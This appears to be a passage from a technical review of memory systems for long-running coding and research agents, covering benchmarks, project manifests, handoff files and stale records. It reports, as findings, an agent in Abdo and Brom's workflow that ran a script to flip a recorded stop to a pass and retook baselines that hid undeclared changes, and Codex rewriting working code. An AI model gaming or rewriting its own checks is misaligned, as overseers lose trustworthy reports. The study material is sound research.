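An extractor has to select what to store before anyone has asked a question. *MemFail* tests this with facts that hold only under some condition. In one example, a man called Thorne builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored memories include the figures and a motivation chart but not the threshold. The model is then asked whether Thorne would start a figure at 5 out of 10. The correct answer is no, but the model answers that he probably wouldn't start a full build, though he might tinker.

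All four systems in the test, including Mem0 and A-MEM, lost such conditions when the text spread them over several sentences. Mem0 also missed details in long passages because its model didn't make enough calls to save them all. A stronger model inside the memory system didn't help, and sometimes made the memories wordier and the answers worse. Storing each conversation whole avoided these losses but made scattered facts harder to gather.

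In the reservoir project, extraction could easily shorten "dropping v1, it breaks when January is mild" to "v1 was dropped". An agent that later needed a model for cold winters would then have no reason to reconsider v1.

This kind of loss may not show in the agent's work. *MemAudit* had agents help 50 simulated users with everyday tasks. Each user could reveal up to 31 hidden facts about themselves during the tasks. Afterwards, a model tried to reconstruct those facts from the agent's memory, and a second model graded each attempt from 0 to 1.

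| Memory | Tasks completed | Score from the whole store | Score from the top five search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0 | – |
| Every message, word for word | 99.9% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| A-MEM | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Mem0 | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.47 |

Agents without memory finished the tasks just as often, so task success didn't measure whether a useful record remained. One-off events were the hardest to recover, especially when the answer depended on linking the event to its consequence. Through search, Mem0 scored 0.24 on those and 0.74 on preferences about how users liked to be helped. A project's decisions look more like the events. For example, an agent might stop using a model because it failed one winter. However, the users and their facts were synthetic, and no agent had to keep track of files.

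### Near-duplicates and faulty merges

A search that returns five memories can fill all five places with versions of the same fact. If the agent has described the corrected readings in a dozen sessions, those notes may crowd out the one that mentions the nightly job. *MemFail* tests a milder version of this problem, where a user mentions several favourite hats in separate conversations and then asks which to pack. Most of the systems failed to retrieve every hat. Returning more memories helped with these questions but did little for most other questions.

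Merging duplicates frees space, but the system has to recognise when two statements are about the same thing. Many systems merge a new statement with its nearest neighbour if their cosine similarity is high enough. Murshed tested this with facts about public figures, asking which value was current after each fact had changed. The right value came first for 85.9% of questions when every statement gave the person's full name, but for only 51.3% when later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Short names also make search harder, which caused part of the fall, but a system that always merged correctly still reached 82.7%.

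Project files are likely to be worse, because the agent may call the same table `buoys_fixed2.csv`, "the corrected readings" and "the clean data".

A wrong merge can also destroy a true fact. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a method in which a model checks the five stored facts nearest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions, a second model answered 98.0% of 150 questions correctly from the resulting database. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, the method deleted facts about people the new statement hadn't mentioned, and the search no longer returned any version of 13.3% of the facts.

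### Old facts returned as current

The main part of *StaleBench* tests what happens when a store contains both versions of a changed fact. For example, the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies, and a question about his current team matches statements about either team equally well. Cosine similarity ranked an outdated statement first for 53.0% of 468 such questions.

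Murshed then gave the top five results to a model, with and without the year of each statement. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B.

| How the store handles old versions | Current fact ranked first | Correct answers, no dates | Correct answers, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything, ranks by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Same, but puts the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
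| Finds the right person, puts the newest statement first, keeps the rest | 98.9% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| Same, but overwrites the older statements | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The last two rows return the same first result for every question. Without dates, the old statements left in the results lowered the model's score by about 66 points and GLM-4.6's by 29.5. The order of the results seems to explain some of this, because when it was reversed, the second row scored above plain similarity instead of below it. Showing the year nearly removed the problem. But the facts arrived in order with correct dates, whereas in a real project someone may mention an old table long after the agent has replaced it.

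A system can also mark a fact as out of date and still return it in searches. Graphiti marked the old fact invalid in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search still returned it, and the model answered 59.3% of questions correctly. When Murshed put the valid facts first, that rose to 89.3%. With the two versions of Mem0, the model answered 62.7% and 72.0% correctly, compared with 57.3% for plain similarity search. Neither version returns the date from which a fact held, so a developer can't fix the problem by showing the model that date.

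In *A-TMA*, Shi, Tang and Tung (2026) call the mixing of old, current and transitional facts "ghost memory". Their method keeps old records, labels every record as current, historical or a transition, and shows the labels to the model that answers. They tested it on ten user profiles with 800 questions, some about the present and some about the past.

| System | Store has both old and current values | Search returns the right evidence | Correct answers |
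|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 0.7% | 30.2% | 18.8% |
| Graphiti/Zep | 100% | 71.1% | 52.4% |
| Graphiti/Zep with labels | 100% | 80.9% | 63.5% |
| A-MEM | 100% | 91.6% | 78.7% |
| A-MEM with labels | 100% | 92.5% | 81.8% |

Mem0 lost most of the information before any question was asked. Graphiti stored the information, but its search missed some of it, and more was lost when the model answered. The labels helped Graphiti most on questions where old and new values conflicted, raising its score on them from 48.0% to 72.0%, while its score on the other questions fell slightly. The model answering the questions had only 3 billion parameters, so a stronger one might need the labels less.

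### When nobody says that anything has changed

In those tests, the new statement gives a new value for the same fact. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that the user only implies. For example, if a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, the assistant should stop planning bike commutes. The benchmark has 400 such cases, hidden in up to 150,000 tokens of chat, with three questions about each. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, one wrongly assumes that it does, and one asks for help that depends on the change without mentioning it.

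| System | Direct question | False assumption | Help that depends on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shortened history | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| Mem0 | 10.3% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

All three memory systems use GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, so the table doesn't show that Gemini would do better without them. Zep and A-MEM scored 6.0% and 5.1% overall.

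LightMem's search returned the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions with a false assumption, but the answer was still wrong in 99% of those cases. The problem began when LightMem stored the new statement. The old statement was among the three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, makes that decision when new information arrives and also checks related facts. For example, if the user is injured, it checks their travel habits. It then treats outdated entries as history and does not build on them. CUPMEM handles false assumptions very well, but Gemini did much better at using the change without being prompted.

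The reservoir project would produce many implied changes. If the engineer mentions that a technician has replaced the buoy near the dam, the agent should not apply the old buoy's drift correction to readings from the new one. Nobody mentioned the correction, so a system that looks only for direct contradictions would leave it in place.

Ordinary accuracy can miss such errors if an answer contains the right fact alongside an outdated one. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, propose a measure called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy, or FAMA:

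FAMA = max(0, P − λ × (1 − F))

P is the share of required facts that the answer includes, and F is the share of outdated facts that it correctly leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of required and outdated facts. Suppose a question has four required facts and two outdated ones, and the answer includes three of the required facts and one of the outdated ones. Then P = 0.75, F = 0.5 and λ = 1/3, so the score is 0.75 − 0.17 = 0.58.

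They applied it to simulated conversations covering a week, a month and a quarter. These are the scores out of 100 for recalling stored information.

| System | Week (155 sessions) | Month (615) | Quarter (1,991) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 71.8 | 41.9 | 40.8 |
| LangMem | 71.2 | 42.0 | 39.1 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 | 21.1 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.2, with as much history as fits | 25.3 | 19.9 | 23.4 |

The best memory systems clearly beat the model that read the raw history, although they used the older GPT-4o-mini to write their answers. But most of their decline came within the first month, and the average penalty for outdated facts grew as the history got longer.

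The systems did much worse on questions that combined several facts. LangMem, the best system on these questions, fell from a score of 30 over a week to 11 over a quarter. In all 25 wrong answers to such questions that Uddin and colleagues examined, the system had fetched only some of the facts it needed. *MemTrace* (2026) found a similar weakness on questions about how something had changed over time. The search system HippoRAG-v2 scored 33.0% on those early in the history and 13.4% late in it.

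### What LoCoMo and LongMemEval measure

Developers usually report results on two older tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LoCoMo's conversations average over 600 turns across 35 sessions, according to *AtomMem* (2026), and the test has 1,540 answerable questions. LongMemEval has 500 questions, and the histories in its commonly used version average about 115,000 tokens, according to *LeanMem* (2026). Both tests are still in use. For example, *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) reports results on them with GPT-6 Luna.

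That history would now easily fit in a single context window. Uddin and colleagues also found that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's depend on at most two earlier sessions. LoCoMo has no facts that later sessions update or delete.

The questions mostly concern personal facts, and their wording usually contains the terms to search for. *LMEB* (2026) quotes one from LoCoMo: "When is Melanie planning on going camping?" A search for "Melanie" and "camping" should find the answer. But a request for a seasonal analysis doesn't indicate to the reservoir agent that a corrected table exists, just as the question about lilies didn't mention the cat.

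An inventory also has to be complete. The answer to "What else writes to this table?" has to cover every job in the project, and five relevant memories may leave out the one that matters. An answer on LoCoMo is correct if it matches the conversation, but in a project, an answer that matches the conversation may be wrong because a file has moved since it was last discussed.

### Structured memories or plain files?

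In Letta's 2025 test, an agent with ordinary file operations and no specialised memory tools scored 74% on LoCoMo. Given LoCoMo's questions, this shows that the benchmark doesn't require a memory database, but not that plain files are enough for a long project.

*LMEB* later compared vector search with an agent that used `grep` on 1,120 LoCoMo questions. The agent found the relevant memories more reliably, but it ran on a much larger model than the vector search did. It used 80,300 tokens per simple question and 208,600 per question that needed several facts. At DeepSeek-V4-Flash's prices, a question still cost well under one US cent.

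Extracted memories take far less room in the context. In *MemAudit*, Mem0's averaged 205 characters, so five take roughly 250 tokens. Structure also gives each memory a place for its source and its date, and the date made a large difference in Murshed's test. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, points out that without a recorded source, an audit can show only the current value, not how it came about. If an entry names `data/v3` as the current table, the engineer would want to see the command that saved it. But a source is useful only if it's right, and in Murshed's test of Mem0 2.0.11, 62% of the memories carried an identifier for a different person or organisation from the one in their text.

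Companies that sell structured memory concede that files have some advantages. Mem0 says that a developer can open a text file, see exactly what the agent knows and find the line that caused a mistake. It thinks this works only while the memory is small, rarely changes and has a single writer. Zep adds that people seldom read the files, and that files break down when several agents write at once or errors build up.

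For the reservoir project, a list of 400 files would be small enough to load whole. At 40 tokens per entry, it would take 16,000 tokens, so the agent wouldn't have to rely on a search to pick the five entries that matter. Each line could include a date and a source, just as a database record can. The objections about changing facts and several writers still apply, because a text file doesn't update itself when the agent replaces a table.

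## How should a manifest be built and kept accurate?

In a good manifest, a script lists all the project's files, because an agent may leave some out or include ones that don't exist. The agent then explains what the files are for, which a script can't do. A person or program has to keep comparing the manifest with the actual files and services. Most of the advice on how to do this comes from engineering practice, while the controlled tests mainly show how much damage an outdated record can do.

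### What goes into an entry?

On day 80, part of the reservoir project's manifest might look like this:

| Path | Purpose | Status | Producer | Last checked | Replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `data/raw/` | Original buoy readings; never overwrite | Current | `scripts/download.py` | Day 78 | – |
| `data/v3/buoys.csv` | Readings with both thermometers corrected | Current | `scripts/fix_drift3.py` | Day 78 | `data/work/buoys_fixed2.csv` |
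| `data/work/buoys_fixed2.csv` | Readings with one thermometer corrected | Replaced on day 61 | `scripts/fix_drift2.py` | Day 61 | `data/work/buoys_final.csv` |
| `results/v1_mild_jan.csv` | Test of model v1 on warm winters (mild January), which it failed | Finished | `scripts/test_v1.py` | Day 33 | – |
| `models/v2/` | Forecasting model in use | Current | `scripts/train_v2.py` | Day 75 | `models/v1/` |
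| Rented server, `/jobs/fetch.sh` | Adds new readings to `data/v3/buoys.csv` every night, in UTC | Running | Agent, day 40 | Day 79 | – |

The second row identifies the table that holds the corrected readings, and the third gives the reason an older one is still there. The fourth includes both "warm winters" and "mild January", so a text search for either phrase finds it. The last row describes something that isn't on the project's disk. An agent that had to convert the timestamps would learn from that row that a nightly job also writes to the table.

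"Last checked" is the date when someone last compared the entry with the thing it describes, not the date of the last edit.

At 30 tokens per entry, a manifest of 400 entries takes 12,000 tokens and one of 2,000 takes 60,000. Rows as full as these would take closer to 50 tokens each, so 30-token rows would have to leave out some columns. The space matters more than the money. At the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, keeping 60,000 tokens in context for a 90-turn session costs about $1.37, compared with $0.27 for 12,000. But 60,000 tokens is 30% of a 200,000-token window, and most of the entries have nothing to do with the current request.

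The agent reads much less when a short top-level list points to detailed ones. If N entries are split into lists of g entries each, the agent reads N/g lines at the top level and g lines in the list it opens. The total, N/g + g, is smallest when g = √N. For 2,000 entries, that means about 45 lists of 45, so the agent reads about 90 lines, or 2,700 tokens.

In practice, grouping entries by subject makes more sense than making the lists equal in size. The agent also has to open the right list, so it again needs a cue. A top-level line such as "Services, including a job that writes to the buoy table" would help with the timestamps, but "services" alone wouldn't.

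OpenAI similarly recommends giving Codex a map it can navigate instead of one huge manual, according to a summary on the Chinese developer site CSDN. Structured documents, work plans and decision logs in the code repository then serve as the project's record. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* says that Claude Code used to depend on `CLAUDE.md` for memory, information and guidance, but can now also share context between sessions through separate memory, artifacts and skills.

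### Files for the next session

A manifest lists what exists, but a new session also needs to know what to do next. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a set of handoff files for this purpose. They addressed two problems that came up when Claude built web applications from short requests such as "build a clone of claude.ai".

The first problem was that the agent tried to build too much at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished and undocumented. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened and spend time getting the application working again. Compaction didn't reliably prevent this, because the summary didn't always include clear instructions. The second problem came later in a project, when the agent would start a new session, see that much of the application worked, and declare the job done.

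Anthropic's solution begins with a special first session, which sets up four things:

- a feature list, with every feature marked as failing
- `claude-progress.txt`, a log of what each session has done
- `init.sh`, a start-up script
- a version history in Git, a program that records successive versions of files

The list for the claude.ai clone had over 200 features. The entry for the button that starts a new chat gave five steps for testing it and had a `passes` field set to false. A later agent that found a half-built application could therefore see which parts were still missing.

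In each later session, the agent first reads the progress notes and runs the start-up script, then works on one feature, saves its changes in Git and updates the notes. According to a third-party summary, also called *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, the agent also tests features in a browser as a user would, which helps it avoid marking a broken feature as passing. The conference organiser AI Engineer explains that Anthropic stored the feature list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than Markdown. The format can't prevent overwriting entirely.

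The feature list records what the project doesn't have yet. In the reservoir project, it could include "seasonal analysis: not done" but would have no place for the replaced tables or the nightly job. A project that produces data and services needs a manifest as well.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that newer models no longer needed context resets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when it estimated that it was near its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, so the harness had to start each session with a fresh context. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't finish early, so the harness could run it in one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into single-feature stages. The coding agent then worked coherently for over two hours during a four-hour run that cost $124.

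The system kept written records even without resets. A planning agent still wrote a full specification, and a separate agent tested the result. In the earlier version, the building and testing agents also used files to agree before each stage on what would count as finished, and one stage had 27 criteria.

These runs took hours. In a project that lasts months, sessions also end because people go home or machines restart, so the next session needs a handoff however well the model handles compaction. The follow-up's advice to remove harness components one at a time and check the effect still applies. Anthropic adopted this method after its first attempt to simplify the harness removed too much at once. The simplified harness performed worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered.

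### Who should write the list?

A program can list paths, sizes and modification times from the file system. Version history adds who changed each file, when, and how they described the change. The list is complete for the folders it covers, but it misses anything not stored in them, such as a nightly job.

An agent can supply the purpose and status of each file, but its memory of what it has made isn't reliable. In Factory's test, summaries tracked files poorly, and the agent in the 391-session project invented some entries. The agent can describe each file when it creates it, while a script records the path and reports files missing from the manifest and entries whose files don't exist. The harness can fill in the producer, since it runs the command that writes the file.

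An agent's own report that a step is finished is also weak evidence. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a progress note comes from the same context that may already be wrong. Better evidence comes from outside that context, such as a tool's response, a test result or a fresh reading of the system the agent changed. The "last checked" date in the reservoir manifest should therefore come from the script that ran the check.

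*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes nine pieces of work in which an agent compared files with a declared list. The work spanned seven projects, including a Fortran program, several books and the paper itself. Before each round of work, the agent in charge recorded the path, size and modification time of every file in the project's output folder. Other agents then carried out tasks, each with a list of the files it could change. After each block of tasks, the agent in charge compared the folder with the original inventory. If it found a change that no task had declared, it was supposed to stop.

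It flagged such changes in 11 of 247 checks:

| Source of the undeclared change | Checks |
|---|---|
| A cloud-sync program | 6 |
| Changes the agent in charge made outside any task, at the users' request or with their approval | 3 |
| A test command that rebuilt files | 1 |
| An agent carrying out a task | 1 |

The sync program wrote temporary files, changed modification times and once restored an old version of a file. Abdo and Brom suggest comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. A hash doesn't change when only the modification time changes, so comparing hashes would remove some of the false alarms. The comparison would still flag a file that had reverted to an old version, which is useful because someone should know about that change.

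The checks stopped the work in only four of the 11 cases. In another, the agent recorded a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change it to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop remained on record. At least three times, the agent also took a new starting inventory that included undeclared changes, so later checks could not detect them.

These are the agent's own records, and Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users. The real number of undeclared changes was higher, since they found others in checks that the agent had passed. They suggest having ordinary software run the checks and enforce the stops, though they haven't tested this.

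Another agent can check the parts of a record that need judgement. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes a system for machine-learning research that keeps a wiki of each project's papers, ideas, experiments and claims for later sessions to build on. A ledger links each experimental claim to its evidence and labels the claim supported, partially supported or invalidated. If an audit finds an experiment unsound, the system can't label the claim fully supported until someone fixes the problem.

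A reviewer that hasn't seen the conversation then compares the numbers in the finished paper with the ledger and the raw results. The reviewer gets file paths instead of a summary from the agent that did the work, so that it judges the work itself. In the reservoir project, a second agent could open `data/v3/buoys.csv` and check that it contains corrections for both thermometers.

### What happens when the record is wrong?

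Agents tend to follow a written record even when they can see that it is out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested this with 40 small Python projects. Each project's instruction file specified conventions, such as printing progress messages, but all the existing code followed different ones, such as writing those messages to a log. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each had to add a feature to every project.

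Without further guidance, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. In half of the 320 runs, an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file told the agent to follow the existing code wherever the documentation disagreed with it, and to report each disagreement.

| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex | Codex with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
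| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 | 80 | 63 | 80 |

Claude Code noticed the conflict almost every time but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 runs, Codex changed working code to match the file, and the project's original tests failed after 17 of those runs.

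Xu and Wu think this happens because the harness presents the instruction file to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the experiment never changed how either source reached the model.

A manifest in a file that the harness always loads could cause the same trouble. If it still contained the instruction "use `buoys_fixed2.csv` for all analysis", an agent might follow it even after seeing the newer table in `data/v3`. A dated description, such as "held the corrected readings on day 12", would be safer because the agent can check it. Xu and Wu similarly distinguish rules, which an agent should obey, from descriptions, which it can compare with the project.

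Their sentence wouldn't suit every project either, because the code was always right in their test. If the engineer adopts a new method before anyone updates the old scripts, an agent that follows the existing code will keep using the old method. The ban on overwriting raw readings should also hold even if a forgotten script overwrites them.

Many instruction files are probably out of date. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after their first version. In another survey, 23.0% of 356 public repositories had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed.

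Tests of instruction files in general have had mixed results. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen et al., 2026) found that the files tended to lower the share of tasks that agents completed and raised costs by over 20%, partly because agents followed unnecessary requirements. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (Lulla et al., 2026) found that agents with such a file ran for about 29% less time and wrote about 17% fewer tokens. Output tokens account for only part of the cost, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But neither supports putting all of a project's information into a file that the agent always reads.

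Material chosen for a particular project can help more. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of earlier work on related software problems, selected in advance for each project. The agents solved 64.6% of 99 tasks, compared with 44.4% without memory and 59.6% with the best of three systems that searched for memories during each task. The total cost was $9.83 with the selected records and $8.80 without memory.

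The same researchers tested the effect of documentation for the wrong version of a software library. The table shows how often the resulting code passed its tests.

| Documents the agent received | Matplotlib (167 tasks) | Torch (45 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct version | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| None | 58.7% | 71.1% |
| Wrong versions | 52.7% | 37.8% |

For Torch, the wrong documents hurt far more than the right ones helped. An outdated manifest entry could do similar harm, because an agent without a manifest at least has to look.

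A correct file also has no effect if the harness doesn't load it. When Zhang, Song and colleagues gave Claude Code nine rules in `CLAUDE.md`, it followed them in 32 of 36 runs. With the same text in `AGENTS.md`, which Claude Code didn't read, it complied in 14 of 36, and it probably would have complied in some of those runs anyway.

### Finding stale entries

Memorix is designed to detect outdated material by recording what depends on what. It stores each version of a file under a hash of its contents, so an edit adds a new version and leaves the old one available. A project's memory is a fixed selection of those versions. When someone stores a new version of a file, Memorix marks every selection that used the old one as stale. The mark appears the next time a session opens a stale selection, and the user decides whether to update it. If the update is a mistake, the user can switch the project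 back to the earlier selection.

In the reservoir project, the seasonal analysis and the forecasts might both depend on `buoys_fixed2.csv`. A system like this would have marked both as stale on day 61, when the agent saved a table with the second thermometer corrected. The "replaces" column alone wouldn't do that, because it links the two tables to each other but not to the results based on them.

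The experiments with Memorix didn't measure whether these marks prevent mistakes. The marks appear only when someone adds the new version to Memorix. To catch a moved folder or a dead server, a script has to check the folder or query the server for when the job last ran.

An entry can also be current without anyone having approved it. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks approval and freshness separately. A value is proposed when an agent submits it, validated when it passes automatic checks, and committed when it meets the project's rule for acceptance, which may require a person's approval. Whatever its approval status, a computed value becomes stale if something it depends on changes. The reservoir manifest has only one status column, so "current" could mean that the engineer has approved the table or only that it is the newest one.

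XFlow also saves a session manifest, which records where the work has stopped and why. In one example, a workflow that prepares a research brief is waiting for someone to approve a list of files for delivery. The manifest names the list, the stage of work and the agent that proposed the list. A new session can then ask for the approval. With only a note reading "brief unfinished", it might write the brief again. A separate ledger records which files the workflow has produced, where they are and which stage owns them.

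Both systems keep history, but they don't make the agent work out the present from it. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, take this furthest. Their agent chooses each action from an explicit record of the current situation:

B = (W, G, E, A)

W is the agent's estimate of the world, with the source of each statement and a level of confidence. G is the goal. E lists what the agent still needs to find out, and A lists what it still needs to change. After each action, the agent drafts an update to B. A checker then looks for statements that contradict each other or the evidence, and the agent revises the draft before it takes effect. For example, the checker should catch a record in which a microwave is both open and closed. In the reservoir manifest, the equivalent would be two tables that are both labeled as the current one.

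This method had the best overall score on four benchmarks with each of three models. The largest relative gains over the best alternative were 22.68% on simulated household tasks and 37.89% on a test of diagnosing faults. Part of the gain comes from the system also detecting when an agent is stuck and redirecting it. The tasks are much shorter than a months-long project.

The list of open questions, E, would be useful in a manifest. An entry such as "not checked since day 70: does the nightly job write UTC?" shows the next session a gap that a list of files can't.

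### Can a new agent take over?

Jarmak proposes testing a project's records by replacing the agent. The first agent works until it has produced a plan, some results and a progress record. A new agent then takes over, with access only to the files that the project has declared as its record. It should identify the same completed steps and choose the same next step as the first agent. If it needs an old conversation, an unlisted file or somebody's memory, the record is incomplete.

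Jarmak found this kind of gap in a personal project, where thirteen workflow files existed only as local copies with no backup or version history. They had survived every restart, but nobody could have restored them after a disk failure.

For the reservoir project, the engineer could give a new agent the manifest and the handoff file and ask which table is current, what writes to it, why v1 was rejected and what to do next. The agent would need to have no access to the transcripts, because it might find the answers there even if the manifest were poor. Any wrong answer would show which entry needs work.

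A new agent should also refuse a saved state that it can't fully read. Suppose a later version of the manifest moves the status of replaced tables to a separate field. A start-up script written for the old format would ignore that field and load all three tables as current. Jarmak writes that partial loading "invents a state the original run never held", and recommends that each saved state include the software and format versions that can read it, the plan it belongs to and the last event it covers. The project also needs a rule for which record to trust on each kind of fact when two records disagree. For example, the agent might trust the server's log on whether the job ran, and the manifest on whether the job is still wanted.

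Abdo and Brom's study provides some evidence that written records let work continue. One book revision went through eight rounds of work in fifteen days, and part of a video-analysis program went through nine in six days. In three projects, a session ran out of context and continued from an automatic summary. The agents then picked up the work from task checkboxes, the log and status fields. The study had no comparison without those files, so it can't show how much they helped.

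Lessons also carried over to later work. After one piece of work, the agent proposed eight entries for the project's memory. The users approved three and rejected five, and the documents for the next piece of work cited the approved ones.

But a round of work on another book stayed marked "in execution" after it had ended. Under the workflow, the next run was supposed to close such a round with the user. A later session included a question about where the work had stopped, but the round stayed open. Anyone who trusted the label would have thought an agent was still working.

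A status such as "running" needs a time limit. A nightly job could save the time of each successful run, and a script could change the job's status to "unknown" if no new time was saved for 26 hours. "Unknown" would be more accurate than "stopped", because the job might have run and failed to save the time.

The same uncertainty arises if an agent stops between doing something and recording it. Suppose the agent starts a job on the server, but its session ends before it adds the job to the manifest. The next agent sees no entry and starts a second copy, so the table receives every reading twice. Jarmak recommends recording the intention first, under an identifier that any retry would reuse. The agent would write "starting job `fetch-buoys`" and then ask the server to start a job with that name. If the session ended there, the next agent would find the entry and check the server. Even if it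 retried without checking, the server could reject the duplicate name.

### Two agents writing at once

Several agents can damage a manifest even if each one updates it correctly. Suppose two agents read the same manifest of 400 entries. The first adds an entry for a new table and saves 401 entries. The second adds an entry for a new chart to its own copy and also saves 401, which erases the entry for the table.

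Memorix prevents a related problem, in which one agent reads files that another is still changing. It prepares the new version separately and then switches to it in one step, so a reader sees either the old version or the new one. This doesn't by itself stop one agent from overwriting another's update if both started from the same old version.

Version numbers can prevent that. Each agent notes the manifest's version when it reads it, and the system accepts a change only if that version is still the latest. Here, the first agent would save version 58. The system would then reject the second agent's change because it was based on version 57, and that agent would have to reread the manifest before adding the chart. Jarmak recommends the same kind of check when two agents might claim the same step of work. The check has to happen before either agent acts, since otherwise both could see that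 the step was free and start it.

An agent that appears to have stopped may still be working. If the harness gives its task to another agent, a delayed command from the first agent can undo the second one's work. Jarmak describes how Google's Chubby, a service that controls access to shared resources, deals with this. Each new owner of a resource gets a higher number, and the system that holds the resource can reject commands that carry a lower number. In the reservoir project, the server could use such numbers to ignore a late command to restart the old nightly job.

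It may be simpler to build the manifest with a script than to have agents edit one shared file. Each agent can write a separate small file for every artifact it creates, and the script can combine them. Two agents would then conflict only if they described the same artifact.

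## What do multi-session experiments show about where memory fails?

Keeping a manifest accurate takes work, and experiments that span many sessions suggest that the failures it would prevent depend on the memory design. Systems that keep rewriting a short text lose details, while systems that store everything often return the wrong item or an old version. Even agents that can answer questions about the past often fail to use the same information in their work.

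### Four kinds of decline

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* introduces AgingBench, which tracks the same facts through 50 to 200 sessions. More than 400 runs tested ten memory systems and six models. Its simulated histories cover six settings: research papers, household life, a project manager's decisions, software planning, a personal notebook, and a mix of travel, shopping and email.

A program inserts facts into ordinary conversations. In one history, the user books a study room and mentions that their library membership number is 46912. Later the user mentions an uncle's number and a cousin's. Other details, such as where the user goes to work, change repeatedly. At set points, the agent answers questions from memory and a program checks the answers against a key. GPT-6 Sol got 99.0% right when given the full history, so nearly all the questions have a clear answer.

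The main runs last 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens, and state every unchanging fact in the first eight. AgingBench then measures four losses:

- Compression: the share of facts that are no longer anywhere in the memory after session 50.
- Interference: the fall in accuracy, from session 8 to session 50, on facts that are still in the memory.
- Revision: the share of changed details for which the agent gives a version other than the current one.
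- Maintenance: the extra share of stored facts that disappears when a different model takes over the memory at session 30, compared with a run without the change.

GPT-6 Luna answered the questions for every result in the table. It also maintained the memory, except in the last column, where GPT-4o-mini did.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
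| Vector search of raw messages | 0% | 37% | 54% | 0% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0% | 27% | 59% | 0% |
| Notebook that the model edits | 9% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| Summary, rewritten every session | 56% | 21% | 13% | 24% |
| Summary plus the latest session in full | 97% | 17% | 4% | −1% |
| A-Mem | 0% | 36% | 74% | 0% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22% | 85% | 0% |
| LightMem | 1% | 23% | 52% | 0% |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11% | 9% | 0% |
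| Mem0 | 8% | 18% | 35% | 1% |

No system is best on all four measures, but SimpleMem comes close. With Claude Haiku 5.5, neither SimpleMem nor the notebook lost more than 6% on any measure.

### Why the summaries lost so much

The design that keeps a summary plus the latest session is the closest of these to ordinary compaction, and it lost almost everything. Each summary was limited to 2% of the length of the history it replaced, about the same compression as in Factory's test. If a summary was still too long after a second attempt, the harness cut off the end.

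In one published case, this rule deleted a fact that the user had mentioned only once, in session 4, which was their loyalty to a skincare brand. GPT-6 Luna first put the fact 40% of the way through its summary, but by session 30 the fact had moved to 93% of the way through. The next five summaries all exceeded the limit, the harness cut between 159 and 630 words from each, and the brand disappeared. So some of the loss comes from the harness, not from the model's judgement about what matters.

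A notebook can also fail suddenly. In the same history, GPT-4o-mini deleted 86 notes in one update and kept five, much like the "context collapse" described earlier. *Always-On Agents* cites a study in which a model kept consolidating a memory, which was useful at first but eventually became worse than no memory.

Newer models do much better with some designs. This table shows the share of unchanging facts that the agent still answered correctly after 50 sessions.

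| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 8% | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Notebook | 19% | 88% | 87% | 92% |
| Vector search of raw messages | 58% | 62% | 62% | 69% |
| Summary plus latest session | 7% | 6% | 2% | 8% |

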